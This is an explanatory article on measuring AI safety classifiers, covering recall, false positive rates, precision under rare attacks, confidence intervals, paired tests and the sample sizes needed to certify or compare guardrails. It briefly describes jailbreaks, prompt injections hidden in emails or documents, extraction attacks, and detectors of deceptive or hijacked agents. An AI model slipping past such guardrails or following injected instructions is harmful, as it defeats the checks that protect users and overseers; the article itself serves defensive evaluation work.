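# Testing Safety Classifiers: Whether a Larger Evaluation Corpus Tells You More Than a Better Classifier

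## What is being compared, and what does "more informative" mean?

A safety classifier is a program that reads text going into or out of an AI system and decides whether to flag it or let it pass. Developers put such classifiers around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, to block dangerous requests and answers. A classifier used this way is called a guardrail. Its owners measure how well it works by testing it on examples that someone has already labeled with the correct answer. Getting these examples takes money or experts' time, and improving the classifier takes both, so a team with a small budget has to choose between testing more and building a better classifier.

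### What a safety classifier looks for

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts malicious inputs into four families. Harmful requests are direct requests for restricted content. Jailbreaks wrap such a request in role-play or another framing to get past the model's own refusals. Prompt injections hijack the model's instructions, sometimes through an email or document that the model reads during a task. Extraction attacks are attempts to obtain hidden system information.

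Other classifiers monitor the model's output. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a deception detector as a tool that should warn when an AI system is systematically trying to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, which excludes cases where the model is merely wrong.

A working guardrail can combine several classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at Anthropic. A classifier that needs very little compute monitors every exchange by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a second, larger classifier, and the system bases its final decision on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first classifier sent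 about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

### From a score to a decision

Most of these classifiers first compute a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. They then flag text that scores above a threshold and pass the rest. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example of a harmless message that can trigger a guardrail: "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The pair of rates at a fixed threshold is the classifier's operating point, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term.

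People choose the threshold in different ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) derives two thresholds from the same scores. One gives the best balance between harmful examples caught and harmless examples passed. The other is the lowest score of any known harmful example. Both are based on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, and the second is guaranteed to catch only the harmful examples among those records, since a new harmful text may score lower. Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of user chats. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guardrail that lets the operator set the threshold and change it with every request.

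Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) shows this tradeoff in guardrails for robot instructions. The strictest setting flagged 1 of 71 harmless instructions. A looser setting flagged 7 of the 71 and still missed between 13% and 62% of the instructions whose harm was only implied, depending on the guardrail. A recall figure is therefore almost useless for comparing two classifiers without the false positive rate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a guardrail without extra training needed a false positive rate of 5 to 10% to match the recall that specially trained versions reached at 1%.

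### A corpus of one hundred messages

Suppose a team tests an attack detector on 100 labelled messages, of which 40 are attacks and 60 are ordinary, and gets the following results.

| | Flagged | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Ordinary messages | 1 | 59 | 60 |

Recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is 1 out of 60, or 1.7%. The size is realistic, since one of the datasets that Fomin uses comes with an official test set of 116 messages. About 43 of those are attacks if attacks are as common there as in the whole dataset.

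A third measure, precision, is the share of flagged examples that are truly harmful. In the table it is 36 out of 37, or 97%, which looks splendid and means little, because the team decided that 40% of its corpus should be attacks. On real traffic precision depends on prevalence, the share of that traffic that is truly harmful:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

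If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags one in sixty of the 9,900 ordinary messages, or 165. Precision drops from 97% to 35%, although the detector hasn't changed. If only one message in a thousand is an attack, precision drops to 5%. These figures assume that the 90% detection rate and 1.7% false positive rate are accurate, which a hundred messages are hardly enough to establish.

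*StepShield* (2026) does the same calculation for detectors of rogue behaviour in AI agents, at a prevalence of 8.1%. A detector with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate has a precision of about 60%. Another catches 86% of the rogue cases but also flags 78% of the harmless ones. Its precision is 8.9%, compared with 8.1% for flagging at random.

A recall of 90% on 40 attacks describes how a classifier performs on those 40 attacks, and its recall on another set can be very different. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, on two collections with the same operating rule. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set and 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, while wrongly blocking about a tenth of the harmless cases in each.

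### Labels for building and labels for testing

Labelled examples can be used to train a classifier or to evaluate it. In training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the labels. Evaluation measures the classifier without changing it. The two sets of examples must be kept separate, because a classifier can do well on examples it was trained on without doing as well on new ones. To test their classifiers on known jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues kept only exchanges from attackers whose work had never been used in training. They were less strict when they combined two classifiers, choosing the weights that did best on the test set itself. This makes the combination look better than it is, though probably not by much, since equal weights did nearly as well.

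Setting the threshold falls between the two jobs. It changes the decisions but not the scores, so the labels used for it no longer provide a clean test. It can also take many labels. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), on systems that answer questions about medical images, divides a fixed stock of labels between adapting the system and setting its threshold, and finds that the threshold needs the larger share when labels are scarce. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reviews work on training wildlife classifiers with few labels and criticizes the field for rarely counting validation labels in the budget. It recommends dividing the budget into two parts and reporting the split.

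The choice between a larger corpus and a better classifier concerns the labels used for testing. A team can enlarge the corpus by adding more examples or by adding new kinds of examples. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government bodies for outside evaluators, the number of items affects statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Diversity lowers the risk that a quirk shared by the items drives the result, and supports broader conclusions.

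### A better system and better knowledge of it

Work on the classifier may make the system safer, while work on the corpus changes what people know about the system. That knowledge can affect which system they deploy, what threshold they set, and what they fix.

The NotInject dataset from *InjecGuard* (2024) provided knowledge about existing detectors without improving any of them. It consists of 339 harmless messages, each containing words that are common in prompt injections. Existing detectors flagged many of these messages, which gave people a basis for choosing between detectors or deciding what to fix in one.

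Anthropic's work provides both a new classifier and evidence about how well it works, and the two can be considered separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request behind it. If the new design is stronger, it was stronger from the day it was introduced, but the evidence for this came from people Anthropic asked to break both systems. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have found about four, so even this many attempts provide rather weak evidence of an improvement.

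A test result is informative, in the sense most useful to a team with a budget, to the extent that it reduces uncertainty that bears on a decision. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which any new fact is informative. The measure for this in decision theory is the value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if somebody made the best possible use of it. It equals the lowest expected loss a team can achieve by choosing before it sees the result, minus the lowest expected loss it can achieve on average by choosing afterward.

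It follows that even a flawless measurement can be worth nothing. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove this for a firm that evaluates an AI agent in service. If the firm cannot adjust its repairs to what the evaluation finds, it loses as much from failures as it would have without the evaluation, however large the sample, and it has also paid for the evaluation. Similarly, ten thousand new test messages would be of no use to a team that is bound by contract to a certain detector at a certain threshold and has no engineer to improve it. A regulator or a customer who still has a choice to make might value them. Findings also have value when repairs are possible but scarce. If the firm can fix only one of two weaknesses, Zhang and Esposito show that knowing which is worse is worth the difference between the two shortfalls. In the running example, the team's four missed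 attacks may hint that the detector is weak on, say, attacks in foreign languages, but the team cannot tell from them whether that weakness deserves the one free engineer.

A result must also help distinguish a good system from a bad one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and measures the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If a campaign has a 90% chance of drawing harm from an unsafe model and a 10% chance of drawing it from an acceptable one, finding no harm gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If the 10% is raised to 85%, five campaigns that find no harm give only 2.92 bits in total. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers, since forty attacks that every detector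 on the market catches cannot help anyone choose between them.

Suppose instead that the team spends its budget on retraining, and true recall rises from 90% to 95%. Out of every thousand attacks, 50 fewer get through, whether or not anyone checks. But the count of 36 out of 40 came from the old version. Without a new test, the team has only the general expectation it started with, that this sort of retraining helps. It cannot distinguish the improvement from a retraining that went wrong and left recall at 85%. It also doesn't know whether the old threshold still suits the new scores. *Operating-Point Failure* has a rule for this last risk, counting a guardrail as damaged if, after an update to the underlying model, false positives at an unchanged threshold have at least doubled or at least halved.

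So an unmeasured improvement can be real and valuable yet leave its owners knowing less about their system than they did before. It can still be the better purchase if the gain is large enough, and how large depends on the costs and probabilities involved. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and credit evaluation with an improvement it may not have caused. The job-interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied became more reliable over five months of regular evaluation, but they do not attribute the gain to the evaluation because there was no comparable agent that went without it.

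### Why safety classifiers are hard to measure

Good knowledge of this task is hard to get, partly because harmful cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five.

The two kinds of error are also not equally harmful. *TRACE* (2026) describes a false positive as blocking safe content and annoying users, and a miss as exposing them to unsafe content. According to Kaur, someone who starts from even odds and thinks a missed danger is a hundred times worse than a needless delay needs a clean result strong enough to shift those odds a hundredfold.

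Once a defence works, attackers look for a way around it, so recall measured on a corpus of last year's attacks may no longer hold for current ones.

Finally, people dispute the labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third class, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples that they could confidently label as strategic deception or not.

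## How much can a few dozen examples show about one classifier?

The detector in the running example flagged 36 of 40 attacks (90%) and 1 of 60 ordinary messages. On another 40 attacks of the same kind, it might flag 34 or 39. The 90% is an estimate of the detector's recall on all attacks of that kind, and with only 40 examples it can be several points too high or too low by chance.

### From a count to a range

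A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate. If people drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a simple proportion, a good method is the one Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Batches of n attacks scatter around a true recall θ with a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Wilson's interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed share. Solving for θ gives the two limits:

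limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of examples, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 40, the numerator is 0.948 ± 0.105 and the denominator is 1.096, so the limits are 77% and 96%. The interval extends 13 points below the estimate and only 6 above it because results vary more from batch to batch when the true recall is 77% (a standard deviation of 6.7 points) than when it is 96% (3.1 points). A true recall far below 90% can therefore still produce 36 out of 40.

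One false positive out of 60 gives a range of 0.3% to 8.9% for the false positive rate. The upper limit is thirty times the lower one.

The team can therefore rule out a recall of 70%, but it cannot tell whether the detector misses one attack in five or one in twenty. A few dozen examples are seldom enough to establish that a classifier is good, though they are often enough to reject a bad one. If the detector had caught only 20 of the 40 attacks, the interval would run from 35% to 65%, and a team that needs 80% could drop the detector without labelling another message.

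More examples narrow the range, but slowly. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many examples, and ten times as many divide the width by about 3.2.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 attacks flagged | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| 360 of 400 attacks flagged | 90% | 87% to 93% |
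| 3,600 of 4,000 attacks flagged | 90% | 89% to 91% |
| 1 of 60 ordinary messages flagged | 1.7% | 0.3% to 8.9% |
| 10 of 600 ordinary messages flagged | 1.7% | 0.9% to 3.0% |

The first 360 extra attacks narrow the recall interval by 13 percentage points, and the next 3,600 narrow it by only 4 more. Growing the corpus from 100 to 1,000 messages by adding ordinary chats doesn't narrow it at all, because recall is measured only on attacks. These figures assume that each example is drawn independently, so near-copies of one attack would narrow the interval less than the same number of independent examples.

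### Why the usual error bar fails on small sets

Most published error bars on AI evaluations come from a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) from the observed share. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In the running example, it gives a recall of 81% to 99% and a false positive rate of −1.6% to 4.9%. A false positive rate can't be negative, and the upper limit of 4.9% is little more than half of Wilson's. If the detector had caught all 40 attacks, the formula would give a recall of 100% with a margin of error of zero.

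Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For every dataset, they computed several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the true rate. The approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times to see how much the average moves, also fell short of 95%. Wilson's interval came close to 95% at every size.

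Bowyer and colleagues call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions. But their simulation probably understates the problem for safety classifiers. It spreads the true rates evenly, while the approximation is least accurate near 0 and 1, and a usable classifier has a false positive rate near 0 and, with luck, a recall near 1. If the true false positive rate is 1 in 60, a batch of 60 harmless messages produces no false alarms 36% of the time, and the formula then gives a false positive rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

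The errors on recall are also lopsided. With 40 attacks and a true recall of 90%, the approximation's intervals contain the true value 91.4% of the time, and Wilson's 94.3%. In more than nine out of ten of the approximation's misses, the detector happened to catch 39 or 40 of the attacks, which put the whole interval above its true recall. A team that uses the approximation will therefore err mostly by trusting its detector too much.

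Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every recall between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 36 catches and 4 misses, this gives a Beta(37, 5) distribution, and the middle 95% of it runs from 77% to 96%, almost the same as Wilson's range. The true recall can be said to have a 95% probability of lying inside the Bayesian interval, which is how most people wrongly interpret a confidence interval. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true recall is, but its range is wider, here 76% to 97%.

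Later work also supports Wilson's method. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson's method and a Bayesian relative called the Jeffreys interval scored best of the methods compared for yes-or-no outcomes on synthetic data, and both kept good coverage on real evaluation results. The choice matters less as the set grows. In an example in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), switching from the simple formula to Wilson's only moves the interval from 84.3–91.7% to 83.8–91.2%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula is adequate when its assumptions hold, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the case. There is little reason to use anything simpler than Wilson's formula, since it takes no extra effort and does no worse on large sets.

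All of these methods need the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. Kaur looked through nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave both numbers exactly. In that result, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response that the graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate is per prompt, but a user's risk depends on the number of harmful responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number that were harmful.

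### False alarms when attacks are rare

An uncertainty of a few percentage points in the false positive rate can make a large difference to precision. Suppose one message in a thousand is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. Precision is about 23% if the false positive rate is 0.3%, but about 1% if it is 8.9%. A service that handles 100,000 messages a day would get 90 true alarms and between about 300 and nearly 9,000 false ones. One person could review the alarms at the low end of that range, but the high end would require a department. The team can't tell from its 60 harmless messages which workload to plan for.

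Uncertainty about recall affects precision much less. With the false positive rate fixed at 1 in 60, raising recall from 77% to 96% raises precision only from 4.4% to 5.5%. A team that worries about the number of false alarms should therefore label more harmless messages. If 10 of 600 harmless messages trigger false alarms, and recall is again 90%, the plausible range for precision narrows to 3–9%.

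Measured detectors show the same drop in precision. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors, and one of them ranks injections above harmless inputs almost perfectly. Its precision is 89% when one input in ten is an injection, but only 7% when one in a thousand is. These figures imply a false positive rate of at most 1.3%, slightly better than the 1.7% the team measured in the running example.

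*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar fall for detectors of software agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case 87.9% of the time. If 2% of cases are attacks and the threshold is set to catch 80% of them, the detector raises 12 false alarms for every true one. If only 0.1% of cases are attacks, its precision is 0.4%, or about one real attack in every 250 alarms. AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, so it doesn't reflect this fall in precision.

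The false positive rate also depends on which harmless examples a team collects. The same detector flags 12% of ordinary agent runs but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. A corpus of 60 easy messages would give a very different false positive rate from a corpus of 60 difficult ones, even though the interval around each rate would be valid.

The range for precision must therefore also reflect uncertainty about prevalence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation with synthetic media, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates and adjusting the false positive rate to the harmless traffic the defence will meet. In its worked example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%.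 If attacks become ten times rarer, the false positive rate must fall to 0.1% to keep precision about the same. The paper also recommends choosing a benchmark's size by how precisely its users need to know the defence's two rates. For a guardrail on busy traffic, this mostly means measuring a very small false positive rate precisely.

### When the classifier makes no mistakes

If the detector had caught all 40 attacks, its estimated miss rate would be zero. But a detector that misses one attack in fifty would also catch 40 in a row about 45% of the time. The team can work out how high the true miss rate could be before catching all 40 became implausible.

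If a classifier misses none of n independent attacks, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true miss rate is θ, the probability of no miss is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ is about 3/n. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who asked what a medical study can conclude when no patient has suffered a given harm.

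For 40 clean attacks the rule gives 7.5%, and the exact figure is 7.2%. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. Wilson's two-sided interval splits the 5% between both ends and is somewhat wider. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) uses Wilson's interval for chatbots' responses to a single scripted situation, with 30 runs for each model and condition. The interval is 0 to 11.4% for a behaviour that never appeared in 30 runs, and 88.6% to 100% for one that appeared every time. The simple formula would have given a width of zero in both cases.

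The rule also gives the number of harmless messages needed to show that precision is acceptable. If one message in a thousand is an attack and recall is 90%, at least half of the alarms will be real only if the false positive rate is below about 0.09%. To establish that with 95% confidence, a team would need about 3,300 harmless messages with no false alarms. The team's 60 harmless messages, even with no false alarms, could show only that the rate is below about 5%.

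### What a clean result is worth

Kaur, of the security company APIsec, builds on this arithmetic in her single-author preprint of July 2026. She writes about testing language models with harmful prompts and counts each harmful answer as a failure. The same formulas apply to a guardrail if the failures counted are attacks that get through.

She compares a model that fails at some worrying rate with one that fails half as often, which she treats as acceptable. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000 and the test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the worse model will give no harmful answers 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result, which is also 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. Multiplying the odds that the model is the worse one by this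 ratio gives the new odds, so someone who began at even odds would still think there was a 44% chance that it was the worse model.

Kaur calls the 59% the false-certification probability, the chance that a system with a given failure rate shows no failure in the test. Her table gives it for several sizes of test:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
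|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites she examined has 2,100 items. A classifier that fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs would very likely show no failures even on that suite.

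Working backwards gives the number of prompts that each claim needs. To shift the odds by a factor k, a clean test needs about 2 × ln(k)/θ prompts, where θ is the worrying rate and the acceptable rate is half of it. Her exact figures are these:

| What a clean result would support | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the worse rate are halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
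| False certification stays below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. But even a small test that finds no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate. After 520 prompts without a failure, a developer may claim a rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that figure instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs.

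Kaur puts the practical limit for a test at 100,000 independent prompts. If the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result on that many prompts cannot even halve the odds. She calls the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget its evidential ceiling. For someone who needs a hundredfold shift, the threshold rises to about 1 in 11,000. She doesn't claim that any particular danger falls below the threshold, since nobody has good estimates of the rates for the gravest ones. But tests of Anthropic's newer safeguards found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, which suggests that failure rates this low do occur in guarded systems, though many attempts by one person are not independent trials.

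For categories below the boundary, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A more discriminating test can also help. In her invented example, a red-teaming campaign worth 3.17 bits provides as much evidence, if it finds nothing, as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To rely on such a campaign, a developer would have to test it on a model known to be unsafe. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers as failures can move a category across the boundary, because it raises the rate being measured.

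She also argues against people who conclude from all this that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, though she accepts their criticisms. If the failure rate worth worrying about is 1 in 100, then 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a system below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. This is a fair reply, provided that 1 in 100 is the right threshold. A system that fails slightly less often can still pass, and it may answer thousands of every million harmful requests.

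Kaur also calculates that, at a worrying rate of 1 in 100 with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. This point is weaker than it looks because, as she notes, a single harmful answer in that test is also evidence for the better model. The worse model should produce about five harmful answers and the better one between two and three. The worrying rate must be between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000 for a single harmful answer to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it.

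She doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, and anyone can check it with a calculator. The failure rates she uses are assumptions, and the formulas hold only for independent prompts that resemble those the system will receive in use. They also require a result with no misses, which a single classifier rarely produces on a large corpus. A detector with 90% recall, for example, has practically no chance of catching 299 attacks in a row, so the team will have misses to count and can use Wilson's interval instead. Clean results occur mostly when a team divides a corpus into categories and some contain only a handful of examples.

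### Emergencies in a cancer clinic's search logs

In *CG-Probes*, for example, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built guardrail classifiers, called probes, that decide whether a cancer patient's message to an AI assistant needs a clinician's attention. These probes compute a risk score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text of the message. The real messages are Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website. Two oncologists graded 200 messages, 90 real and 110 synthetic. The synthetic ones were added because real emergencies are scarce in search logs.

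The most important safety result rests on very few queries. The probe missed none of the 28 real queries that a language model had labelled as clear medical emergencies, meaning that it graded none of them as harmless. It also missed none of the 9 emergencies that the oncologists had labelled.

If a probe misses none of 28 emergencies, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 10%. If it misses none of 9, the limit is about 28%. (The rule of three would give 33% for 9, but it is a poor approximation for samples this small.) A probe that misses one emergency in ten would still catch all 9 about 39% of the time. The 9 emergencies labelled by clinicians therefore can't rule out a probe that misses one in four, and the 10% limit holds only if the language model labelled the other queries correctly.

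Řeháček and colleagues disclose most of this. They give both counts and say who supplied the labels. They chose the best of 13 probe configurations using the same 90 real queries on which they report results, and they warn that this inflates the probe's performance. They claim only that the probe is competitive with two openly available language models, because a formal test on 89 queries could establish equivalence only to within 0.18 on an agreement scale. On that scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All the queries come from one hospital and are in one language, and the probes are not in use with patients.

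The same corpus gives firmer evidence about false alarms. The probe escalated 19.5% of 133 harmless real queries (Wilson interval 14% to 27%). A hospital using the probe at this threshold could expect to review at least one in seven harmless queries of this kind, but the share of emergencies the probe would still miss could be zero or one in ten.

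## Can a small corpus show that a new classifier is better?

Suppose the team revises its detector and tests it on the same 100 messages. The new version catches 38 of the 40 attacks, where the old one caught 36, so measured recall rises from 90% to 95%. But Wilson's interval is 83% to 99% for the new version and 77% to 96% for the old one, so the two ranges mostly overlap. If the results came from two separate sets of 40 attacks, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing proportions, would give a p-value of 0.68, meaning that two equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about two times in three.

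The team can make a sharper comparison, because it ran both versions on the same attacks.

### Only the disagreements count

Suppose that, of 40 attacks, both versions catch 36, both miss 2, and only the new version catches the other 2. Only those last 2 attacks give a reason to prefer one version. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the examples on which two classifiers differ. An example is a repair if the new version gets it right and the old one got it wrong, and a break if the reverse happens. If the two versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to be a repair or a break. The exact form of the test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

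For two repairs and no breaks, that is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Researchers usually ask for a p-value below 0.05. Five repairs without a break give 0.0625, and six give 0.031. Every break raises the number of repairs needed:

| Breaks | Repairs needed for p < 0.05 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

The old detector missed only four attacks, so the new one can repair at most four misses. Even if it caught all 40 attacks, the p-value would be 0.125, so no classifier could pass this test on these attacks. The team could have worked that out before starting the revision. At 90% recall, a corpus needs about 60 attacks before the old version can be expected to miss six, and the new version would then have to repair all six to pass.

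The 60 ordinary messages can't show much improvement either, because the old version raised only one false alarm on them. The team still has to check them, since a version that simply flags more text will also catch more attacks, but 60 messages could easily be too few to reveal an increase in false alarms. If the new version keeps the old false alarm and adds five more, its false positive rate rises from 1.7% to 10%, yet the p-value is 0.06.

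A p-value of 0.5 does not mean that the two versions are equally good. If the team starts by treating every possible share of repairs among the disagreements as equally likely, then after two repairs and no breaks there is an 87.5% probability that the new version has higher recall on attacks of this kind. That is a decent reason to switch if false alarms have not risen and switching has no other drawback, but it is a poor basis for telling a customer that the new version is better.

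### How many attacks a fair comparison needs

Before collecting more attacks, the team can calculate the power of a comparison, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose true recall rises from 90% to 95%. With a separate set of attacks for each version, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430

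The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two versions' results, and 0.05 is the difference the test should detect. The two sets together contain 860 attacks.

With shared attacks, the bracket holds the variance of the difference between the two results on the same attack. If the new version repairs 7% of all attacks and breaks 2%, that variance is 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05² = 0.0875, compared with 0.1375 for separate sets. The formula then gives about 275 attacks, and a slightly more careful version gives 280. (The exact test is a little stricter and needs somewhat more.) The saving depends on how much the two versions' mistakes overlap:

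| Attacks repaired | Attacks broken | Shared attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 155 |
| 7% | 2% | about 280 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | about 440 |

In the last row the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the variance. It still nearly halves the labelling, because one set of 440 replaces two sets of 430. These figures again assume independent attacks. On a fresh set of 40 attacks, with 7% repairs and 2% breaks, the chance of a significant result is about 3%.

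Paired tests are old, but language-model researchers made little use of them until *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the method for their field. Miller, of Anthropic, recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question and computing the standard error from those differences. Because two models tend to get the same questions wrong, this gives a narrower confidence interval without requiring more questions. Miller's sample-size formula is the one above with an extra term for models whose answers to the same question vary between tries. In the paper's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions.

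For a fixed number of questions, the formula can also give the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference the test would detect with the chosen power. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, drawing ten answers per question instead of one lowers this minimum from 13.2 points to 7.5. Drawing more answers helps by averaging out randomness, which may be large in a language-model guardrail that samples its verdict but is absent from a classifier that always gives the same text the same score.

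The 7% and 2% are guesses, but measurements of language models suggest they are reasonable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and finds that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At 90% accuracy that is 0.09, close to the 0.0875 used above. Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, so the rule may not hold for safety classifiers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, about 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers.

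*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that makes such tests easier to run. The library takes a table of results for each example and returns a confidence interval and a paired test. It uses the exact McNemar test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation when there are more, and it can calculate power. It also corrects for multiple comparisons by Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Chandrahas applied it to nine language models' published scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs, though each would have been significant in an uncorrected two-sample test. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not run paired tests, which would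 probably have found more of the gaps significant.

Showing an improvement takes far more examples when failures are rare. Kaur calculated how many prompts are needed to show that a model's rate of harmful answers has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. For 80% power, a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, needs about 3,679 prompts per model, and a two-sided test needs 4,670. Two widely used suites, HarmBench and AdvBench, have 400 and 520 prompts, which give them 18.7% and 22.6% power, so a developer using either one would fail to detect a real halving about four times in five. Even the largest suite Kaur examined reaches only 59.3% power.

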